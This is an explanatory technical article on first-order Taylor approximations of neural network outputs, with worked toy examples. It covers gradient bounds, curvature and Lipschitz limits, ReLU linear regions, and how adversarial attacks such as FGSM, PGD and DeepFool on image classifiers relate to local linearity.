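# First-order Taylor approximation of neural network outputs: what it shows about robustness and sensitivity to input changes

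## How a network's output is approximated near one input

A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a function, close to one chosen point, by the linear function that has the same value and slopes there. Brook Taylor stated a version of the underlying theorem in 1715, and James Gregory had one in 1671. The method applies to neural networks with little change because a computer can calculate a network's slopes efficiently. Researchers use it to predict how far a network's output will move when its input changes a little, such as when some pixels of a photograph get slightly darker. The prediction's accuracy depends on the size of the change and on how sharply the output curves near the original input, so the approximation alone does not guarantee how far the output will move.

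### A network as a function

With its weights fixed after training, a neural network is a function from a vector to one or more numbers. For an image classifier, the vector holds the brightness of every pixel in each colour channel, which is 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 colour image. The output is one score per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and researchers mostly work with the logarithm of a probability, the *log probability*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, which for a classifier is usually minus the log probability of the correct class. A logit, a log probability and a loss are each a single number that depends on the input, so any of them can be the function $f$ whose changes one wants to predict.

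A toy case, small enough to check on a calculator, will serve throughout. Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, and let the logit of A exceed that of B by $a = 2x_1 - x_2$. When $a$ is positive the classifier picks A, and $a$ is then its *margin*, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. With only two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, so the log probability of A is

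$$f(x) = \log \sigma(2x_1 - x_2).$$

At the input $(1,1)$ the margin is 1, the probability of A is 0.731 and $f$ is −0.313.

### The gradient, the Jacobian and the backward pass

The *input gradient* $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to every input coordinate. In the example the derivative of $\log\sigma(a)$ is $1-\sigma(a)$, or 0.269 at $a=1$, and the chain rule multiplies this by 2 for $x_1$ and by −1 for $x_2$:

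$$\nabla f(1,1) \approx (0.538,\ -0.269).$$

So increasing $x_1$ by a small amount raises the log probability by about 0.538 times that amount, and increasing $x_2$ by a small amount lowers it by about 0.269 times that amount.

A network with several outputs has one such gradient for each, and stacking them as rows gives the *Jacobian*. For an ordinary layered network it has a simple form, which Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) derive in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant vector, and passes every resulting number through an activation function. For a small enough change the activation function acts like multiplication by its own slope. A layer therefore turns a small change $\delta$ into roughly $DW\delta$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes at the current input, and $L$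 layers in a row give

$$J = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.$$

The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the slopes in the $D$ matrices change with the input and account for all of the network's nonlinearity.

Software usually computes the derivatives by reverse-mode automatic differentiation rather than by multiplying these matrices out. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in their survey *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, is a special case of this method. The program first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values, here $a = 1$, $s = \sigma(a) = 0.731$ and $f = \log s = -0.313$, then works backwards from the output. The derivative of $\log s$ is $1/s = 1.368$, the slope of the sigmoid is $s(1-s) = 0.197$, and their product is 0.269. The last step is to multiply by 2 and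 by −1.

Reverse-mode differentiation computes every partial derivative of an output in one backward pass, whether the input has two coordinates or 150,528. Computing a gradient this way takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much. Changing each coordinate in turn and measuring the effect on the output requires at least one extra run per coordinate. When Baydin and colleagues timed both methods on a function of 50 variables, changing each coordinate took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function, and reverse mode took about twice as long. The backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the weights during training also gives the gradient with respect to the input. A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. Forward-mode differentiation can compute $J\delta$, the predicted effect of a single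 perturbation $\delta$, in one pass without computing the full Jacobian.

### Taylor's theorem and the remainder

Write the change in the input as $\delta$. Then

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + R(\delta).$$

The middle term is the *linear estimate* of the change in output. The last term, the *remainder* $R(\delta)$, is the rest of the change. If $f$ is differentiable at $x$, Taylor's theorem guarantees that $R(\delta)$ shrinks faster than $\delta$ as $\delta$ approaches zero. This does not determine how large the remainder is for a step of a given size, such as 0.1.

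A definite answer needs the second derivatives. The *Hessian* $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of all of them, and it measures *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient itself changes from place to place. If $f$ has continuous second derivatives along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the remainder equals $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 f(\xi)\,\delta$ for some point $\xi$ on that line. The theorem does not identify $\xi$, so one has to allow for the worst. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a vector (its spectral norm) anywhere in the region under study. Then

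$$|R(\delta)| \le \tfrac12 K \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

half the maximum curvature times the squared length of the step.

In the example, the remainder is easiest to bound using the margin $a$. The second derivative of $\log\sigma(a)$ is $-\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, which has magnitude at most 1/4, reached at $a = 0$. If neither coordinate moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin moves by at most $3\varepsilon$, so the remainder is at most $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot(3\varepsilon)^2 = 1.125\,\varepsilon^2$. This bound is about 0.011 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1.125 for $\varepsilon = 1$. Making a step ten times as long multiplies the bound by 100 but the linear estimate by only 10, so an approximation that is very accurate for small steps can be useless for larger ones.

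The size of the Hessian alone can be a misleading measure of how good the linear approximation is. Multiplying $f$ by ten makes both the Hessian and the gradient ten times larger, so the relative error stays the same. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures nonlinearity by the *normalized curvature*, which is the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To leading order, the remainder as a fraction of the largest possible linear change for a step of the same length is at most half the normalized curvature times that length. At $(1,1)$ the normalized curvature of the example is about 1.64, so the estimated error for a step of length 0.1 directly opposite the gradient is about 8 percent, compared with an actual error of 8.4 percent.

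### The largest change the linear estimate allows

Robustness research usually fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the worst direction. "Size" can mean several things. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For the $\ell_2$ norm the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality settles how large the linear estimate can get:

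$$|\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

with equality when $\delta$ points along the gradient or directly against it.

If the perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, no $|\delta_i|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the dot product $\sum_i \partial_i f\,\delta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$. This bound and the $\ell_2$ bound are both cases of Hölder's inequality. For a perturbation whose $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the inequality bounds the dot product by $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This quantity is the *linear bound*. The $\ell_q$ norm is the *dual norm* of the $\ell_p$ norm, so $\ell_2$ is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other.

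Some perturbation always attains this bound, and Balda and colleagues give that perturbation in closed form for every $p$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that lowers $f$ the most, to first order, shifts every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its partial derivative. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, it points directly opposite the gradient. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, it shifts only the coordinate whose partial derivative is largest in magnitude, by the full $\varepsilon$.

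At $(1,1)$ the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is 0.538 + 0.269 = 0.807, so the linear bound for an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.1 is 0.081, which the step $(-0.1, +0.1)$ attains. For a change of the same size, the linear bound is 0.060 in $\ell_2$ and 0.054 in $\ell_1$. The $\ell_\infty$ bound is the highest because every coordinate can move by the full 0.1 at once. The difference between the bounds would be much larger with 150,528 inputs than with the two here.

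### An estimate, a bound on the estimate, and a bound on the output

The linear estimate predicts how one perturbation changes the output. The linear bound is the largest value this estimate can take over all perturbations of a given size. The true change can exceed the bound because the Cauchy-Schwarz and Hölder inequalities apply only to the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation, not to the Taylor remainder.

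In the example, even the step $(-0.1, +0.1)$, which lowers the margin from 1 to 0.7, reduces the log probability by 0.090, more than the linear bound of 0.081. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the margin falls to −2, the classifier switches to B, and the log probability drops by 1.81, while the linear bound is 0.81.

Two common methods bound the output itself. One adds a limit on the remainder to the first-order estimate. This gives 0.081 + 0.011 = 0.092 for the small step and 0.81 + 1.125 = 1.93 for the large one, and the true drops are within both bounds. The other uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the size of the input change within a stated region. Here the slope $1-\sigma(a)$ is always below 1, so $L = 3$ holds everywhere for $\ell_\infty$ changes. Inside the small box around $(1,1)$, the margin stays above 0.7 and the slope stays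 below 0.332, so $L$ can be reduced to 0.995.

| Largest drop in $f$ from $(1,1)$, $\ell_\infty$ change of at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | Valid limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound | 0.0807 | 0.807 | no |
| Linear bound plus the curvature term at $(1,1)$ | 0.0895 | 1.692 | no |
| **True worst drop** | **0.0899** | **1.814** | |
| Linear bound plus the remainder bound | 0.0919 | 1.932 | yes |
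| Lipschitz constant for the box alone | 0.0995 | 2.642 | yes |
| Lipschitz constant for all inputs | 0.3000 | 3.000 | yes |

The second row is the easiest to mistake for a guarantee. It includes a second-order term, but uses the curvature at the starting point instead of the largest curvature in the region. The function curves more sharply towards $a = 0$, so the true drop is slightly larger than this estimate. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, similarly bound the terms of the Taylor series at an image using the gradient norm and the top Hessian eigenvalue at that image. They use these quantities as indicators of instability, which is reasonable because larger values do suggest that a small perturbation can change the prediction. However, the quantities cannot certify robustness without a bound on the omitted terms.

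A Lipschitz constant for a region must be at least as large as the gradient norm at every point in the region, so the gradient norm at one point cannot stand in for it. The linear bound is therefore never larger than the Lipschitz bound, and it looks sharper only because it ignores the rest of the region.

The linear bound is a valid limit on increases in $f$ at any step size, but not on decreases, because the log sigmoid curves downwards everywhere and so its graph never rises above a tangent line. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the log probability can rise by at most 0.072, and the linear bound is 0.081. A real network mixes upward and downward curvature, so in general the linear bound is not guaranteed to hold in either direction.

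Which of the valid bounds is better depends on the step. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, prove that the gradient-plus-curvature bound is at least as tight as the Lipschitz bound up to a certain radius. For $\ell_\infty$ changes to $n$ inputs that radius is

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{2\,(L - \|\nabla f(x)\|_1)}{nK}.$$

With $L = 3$, $n = 2$ and $K = 5/4$, the toy classifier has a radius of about 1.75. Beyond it, the quadratic term may dominate, and the cruder Lipschitz bound can be the tighter of the two. The radius has $n$ in its denominator because a perturbation that moves all $n$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$ has a squared length of $n\varepsilon^2$. For images, the curvature term therefore grows with the number of pixels, which shrinks the radius.

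Finding $L$ and $K$ is difficult for a real network. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant, but it is usually far too large, and much of Sharifi and Fazlyab's work goes into tightening it while keeping it valid. They then split the input region into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds on each are tight enough. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, adding the gradient and curvature cut the number of boxes from 4.89 million to 0.93 million and the running time from about 679 seconds to 386. Running time rises steeply with depth. On small random networks with two inputs, their method took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 with two and 47.5 with three. Image classifiers are much larger than these networks, and language models larger still, which helps explain why so much work on large networks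 stops at the linear estimate. The section "From gradients to a guaranteed safe distance" covers methods that turn gradients into certified distances for classifiers.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Sharifi and Fazlyab's curvature bound assumes smooth activation functions. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU is straight on either side of zero but has a kink at zero, where its second derivative does not exist. Softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth substitute. It equals the log sigmoid from the running example with the signs of its input and output flipped.

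A ReLU network is piecewise linear because it combines piecewise linear activations with weight matrices. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) describes the regions where the network is linear. For a given input $x$, each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the slopes in the $D$ matrices above stay fixed at 1 or 0, and the network is one linear function plus a constant. Each unit switches along a flat surface in input space, so the inputs that share a pattern with $x$ form a polytope, a many-sided region with flat faces. The first-order expansion is exact inside this region.

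The approximation can lose accuracy abruptly at the edge of the region. Suppose the log sigmoid is replaced by $g(x) = \max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1,1)$ its gradient is $(2,-1)$, and the linear bound for an $\ell_\infty$ change of $\varepsilon$ is $3\varepsilon$. This equals the true worst drop until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3, where the unit switches off. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the linear estimate is a drop of 3, but the true drop is 1. The linear estimate can also be too small, which is worse for safety. At $(1, 2.1)$ the unit is off, so the gradient and the linear bound are both zero, yet increasing $x_1$ and decreasing $x_2$ by 0.1 each raises the output to 0.2. This is a small example of *gradient masking*, in which the gradient at a point gives no indication that nearby inputs change the output.

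When a step crosses several regions, the true change is still a sum of linear pieces. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, derives the change by adding the local slopes along the step, each weighted by the share of the path in its region. For the drop from $(1,1)$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, a third of the path has a slope of −3 and two thirds have a slope of 0, which gives −1 and matches the true change. The linear estimate assumes that the starting region's slope holds along the whole path.

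How soon a step reaches the edge of a linear region depends on the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, find that in a network with random initial weights, the average distance to the nearest edge is roughly inversely proportional to that number. Normal training does not seem to make the regions large enough for a useful robustness guarantee, as Croce and colleagues show with small networks of one hidden layer. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, call the derivatives of deep networks inherently unstable for much the same reason.

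The linear estimate can still be useful outside the region where it is exact, even if that region is small, because the slope may change little across the region's edge. Some evidence comes from networks with leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) added random noise to the inputs of such networks and compared the linearized output with simulations. The output distributions matched well even for large noise, which Diamzon and Venturi attribute to errors at individual units cancelling as they pass through the layers. Adams and Venturi (2026) extend the method to uncertain weights in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, where the expansion is also exact only while the pattern of active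 units stays the same.

This is good news about random noise, and I would not stretch it to cover an attacker.

Errors that cancel on average may not cancel for a perturbation chosen to do the most damage. Random perturbations also typically change the linearized output less than the worst-case perturbation does. If each input of the toy classifier varies at random between −0.1 and +0.1, Diamzon and Venturi's formula for the linearized output gives a standard deviation of 0.035, less than half of the worst-case linear bound of 0.081.

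### Text as input

Everything so far assumes that the input can change by an arbitrarily small amount, which text cannot do. A language model reads *tokens*, units of text such as words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. A *one-hot vector* represents a token with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by a matrix of learned numbers gives the token's *embedding*, the vector the model computes with. Each layer then produces a new vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token position. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a logit for each possible next token.

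A derivative is the limit of a ratio as the step shrinks to zero, but steps between tokens can't shrink this way because there is no token a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The embeddings of the two words, however, are points in a continuous space, and the layers that follow accept any vector in it, so the gradient with respect to the embedding exists. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector also exists if its entries can take fractional values, although a mixture of nine tenths "cat" and one tenth "dog" doesn't correspond to any token a user could enter.

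The first-order approximation suits random noise on the embeddings well, because the noise can be made as small as the researcher likes. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), which uses the sensitivity of language models to detect stubborn errors, adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the embeddings and estimates the change in a late hidden state as $J\delta$. To bound that change, the paper separately assumes that the network has a local Lipschitz constant. The linear estimate does not provide this constant, and the bound has no numerical value until the constant is given one. Unlike noise, a token swap cannot be made arbitrarily small. Replacing "cat" with "dog" moves the embedding by the full distance between the two vectors, so the linear estimate is useful for token swaps only if it holds over that entire distance.

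## The fast gradient sign method on image classifiers

Researchers first made serious use of the linear estimate on image classifiers, whose input pixels, unlike tokens, can change by very small amounts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a slow numerical search to find the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried, and called the altered images *adversarial examples*. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51 percent.

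Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so rare that an ordinary test image almost never falls into one, yet so finely scattered that every image has one nearby, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Only a very irregular function could have such pockets, so researchers suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples.

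A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks are too linear and that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.

### Deriving the attack

Let $f$ be the loss on the correct class, which an attacker wants to raise, and let the attacker change every pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. The linear estimate of the change in loss is a sum with one term $\partial_i f(x)\,\delta_i$ per pixel value, and each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the partial derivative. The attacker therefore takes the step

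$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It takes the step that attains the linear bound under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. For the toy classifier at $(1,1)$, that step is $(-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon)$. The attack needs one backward pass, whereas the earlier search needed many.

### Why adversarial changes add up and random ones cancel

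Suppose that all $n$ partial derivatives have the same size $g$. Under the attack, every pixel value contributes $\varepsilon g$ to the linear estimate, for a total of $\varepsilon g n$. If each value instead goes up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random with equal probability, the contributions of $+\varepsilon g$ and $-\varepsilon g$ mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon g\sqrt{n}$. The attack therefore changes the linear estimate more than typical random noise of the same size by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

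If an attack shifts every pixel value by one level on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, random noise would have to shift every value by 388 levels to have the same typical effect, which is more than the scale contains.

The partial derivatives of a real network differ in size, so the factor is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient divided by its $\ell_2$ norm, which can't exceed $\sqrt n$. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, the factor is about $0.8\sqrt n$, or 310 for the colour image, so moderate unevenness reduces it only a little. It would be much smaller if the gradient were concentrated on a few pixels.

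Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point with a linear model. A perturbation of fixed $\ell_\infty$ size can shift the model's score by an amount proportional to $n$, even if each pixel changes by less than an 8-bit image file can record. They compared this to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights and ignores much stronger signals that don't. The section "Input dimension and the size of the gradient" covers whether the gradients of real networks behave this way as images get larger.

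### What the experiments found

The cleanest test used logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid, as the toy classifier does. FGSM is exact for this model, meaning that no other change within the limit raises the loss more. This is because the loss depends on the pixels only through the weighted sum, and FGSM moves that sum as far as possible in the wrong direction. The size of the rise can still differ from the linear estimate, as it does in the toy example. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent on a model that tells 3s from 7s.

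Other classifiers did little better. The softmax classifier in the table has no hidden layers, and a maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
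| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout, trained on FGSM images | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Maxout, trained with noise of ±$\varepsilon$ per pixel | MNIST | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to $\varepsilon$ | MNIST | 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, a visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Their best-known example is closer to an invisible attack. They changed a photograph of a panda by $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about one brightness level, and GoogLeNet, a large classifier of everyday photographs, assigned it to a different class. This result is for a single image, so it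 doesn't give an error rate.

The last three rows test whether the effects of random noise mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images, which they regenerated as the weights changed, and the error under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped. This would be expected if the effects of the noise mostly cancel, because the training images would then rarely contain a harmful perturbation. The 17.9 percent error applies only to the one-step attack. "Training networks to be locally linear" describes how one-step training can fail against stronger attacks.

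Two further results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the attack direction, the logits were nearly piecewise linear in $\varepsilon$, and the wrong answer held over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. They would agree this often if both had learned roughly the same linear function from the data, but the agreement is hard to explain if they had learned two very irregular functions.

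### What a successful step does not establish

FGSM works, so the signs of the gradient point in a harmful direction. The remainder can still be large, because the attack succeeds as long as it pushes the margin below zero. In the toy example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the remainder is larger than the linear estimate, and the classifier still switches from A to B.

The gradient at the original image does not hold over long distances. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a measurement by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate under FGSM stayed at around 63 to 69 percent for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 brightness levels. If the gradient had held, the longest step would have raised the loss 16 times as much as the shortest, and the model would have classified hardly any image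 correctly.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one linear region of a piecewise linear network to the next. They found that the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crossed many regions. For normally trained networks on one dataset, it typically crossed about 1.36 times as many as a line of the same length in a random direction. They concluded that they had falsified the central assumption of the linear explanation, that an image and its adversarial counterpart share a linear region.

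Sotoudeh and Thakur noticed that the linear explanation could still hold when the path to the adversarial example crosses many linear regions, as long as the gradient stays roughly the same throughout. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the path and found an average difference of more than 250 percent. This is a more serious problem for the linear explanation than the number of crossings, but it doesn't measure the remainder of the Taylor approximation. The change in output depends only on each gradient's component along the step, which can stay large while thousands of other components change. The result does rule out a single tangent plane describing the network all the way to the adversarial example.

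### Linearising more than once

Stronger attacks keep the linear estimate and recompute it as they go. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for the shortest route to a different class. If the margin were a linear function $m(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the shortest step to the boundary in $\ell_2$ would be

$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

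DeepFool replaces $w$ with the margin's gradient, takes the step, and repeats with the gradient at the new point until the class changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and steps toward the closest boundary. In the toy example, the step from $(1,1)$ is $(-0.4, 0.2)$, which reaches the boundary exactly because the margin is linear.

On real networks DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps, which is decent evidence that margins curve only mildly over such short distances. This fits the linear account well, but the comparison with FGSM fits it less well. On four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM needed an $\ell_\infty$ change about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single $\varepsilon$ for all images, just large enough for FGSM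 to fool the network on 90 percent of them, while DeepFool fits the size to each image. But they also found that on some datasets FGSM failed on a few images however large they made $\varepsilon$, which means the direction was wrong for those images.

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, fixes $\varepsilon$ and looks for the highest loss within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the allowed box and repeat

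$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x^t))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the box. A single step of length $\varepsilon$ from the original image is FGSM. For the toy classifier the repetition gains nothing, because the signs of its gradient are the same everywhere.

On a real network, taking several gradient steps does lower accuracy more than taking one. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist PGD and attacked it with $\varepsilon$ equal to 8 brightness levels. Accuracy was 87.3 percent on clean images, 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8 percent under PGD with 20 steps. FGSM's single step caused about three quarters of the accuracy loss that 20 steps of PGD caused. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's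 accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

PGD also found some perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the original image was negative. By the linear estimate, these should have lowered the loss, but they raised it. PGD's perturbations aligned less with the original gradient as $\varepsilon$ grew. For smaller $\varepsilon$, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to produce similar images. Whether networks are "too linear" therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

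### Rival explanations

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument from dimension. A larger image gives the perturbation more pixels to work with, but it also increases the score the perturbation has to overcome, so the balance between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 and trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at each size. At both sizes, fooling the classifier on 99 percent of the digits took a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel. Enlarging an image this way mostly adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so the test shows less about images whose extra pixels add new detail.

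They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is half random noise and half solid black or solid white, and the classifier learns to ignore the noise. An image reaches the decision boundary only when its solid half is turned grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle of its decision boundary. Images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and very little in others. The boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation with almost no effect on accuracy, but it then runs very close to every image. In one of their calculations, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class assigned to only 0.2 percent of the data. They suspect that overfitting causes the tilt,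 because in their MNIST experiments, linear classifiers with weaker penalties on large weights tilted more and were easier to fool. On this view, small changes still add up across pixels, but linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, because the weights must also point toward a direction in which images vary little.

Overfitting already looked like a doubtful explanation for adversarial examples in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that some of these examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave stronger evidence against it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class, so the new labels looked wrong to a person. A fresh network trained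 only on these images classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent in a harder version, where every image of a given true class received the same wrong label, which made the visible content consistently misleading.

The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the class. Ilyas and colleagues call these *non-robust features*, meaning patterns that correlate with the correct label across the dataset but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM supports the linear explanation, but they consider that explanation insufficient. Some adversarial examples violate local linearity, they note, and less linear classifiers are not more robust.

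The linearity and non-robust features accounts are easier to combine than the papers' titles suggest. Non-robust features explain why the gradient points in a particular direction, and linearity explains how tiny input changes in that direction add up to a different classification. Goodfellow's "accidental steganography", in which a model relies on a faint signal that people overlook, is close to the idea of a non-robust feature.

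The features account also has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, and proposes that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

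The strongest support for the linear account comes from untrained networks. A network with random weights has learned no features and cannot have overfitted, so neither rival explanation applies. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient is very likely to flip the sign of such a network's output. The step's length is roughly the input's length divided by the square root of the number of input values, or about 1/388 of the input's length for the colour image above. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the existence of adversarial examples to deeper networks and traces it to their being almost linear over a fairly large region around the input. Some other proofs rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks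 with General Activations* (2022) points out that these explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, not why a method as crude as FGSM finds them. Near-linearity can therefore be enough to cause adversarial examples, although in trained networks the features learned from the data also contribute.

### Attacks on image classifiers in 2026

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that successful attacks still substantially reduce accuracy, even in state-of-the-art systems. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that FGSM and PGD remain prominent attacks and that adversarial training remains one of the most effective defences. Researchers can evaluate robustness reliably with AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks that needs no tuning. New attacks also continue to appear, such as the one in *SDM* (2026), which reaches state-of-the-art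 success rates with about as much computation as earlier methods.

Gradient attacks are also used on models other than ordinary classifiers. *PDA* (2026) proposes a defence for models that take both images and text, and tests it against PGD with limits of 2 to 8 brightness levels. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) applies gradient-based attacks to software designed to detect AI-generated images.

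Most of this work assumes a *white-box* attacker, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines as one who knows the network's weights, its gradients and any defence in place. An outsider attacking a commercial service usually has none of this information, and can only compute the gradient on a substitute model and hope that the resulting perturbation also fools the target. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites evidence that this works much less well when the substitute differs from the target in architecture or training data. The paper therefore tests deployed image-moderation services with simple image transformations, which require no gradient.

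## Input dimension and the size of the gradient

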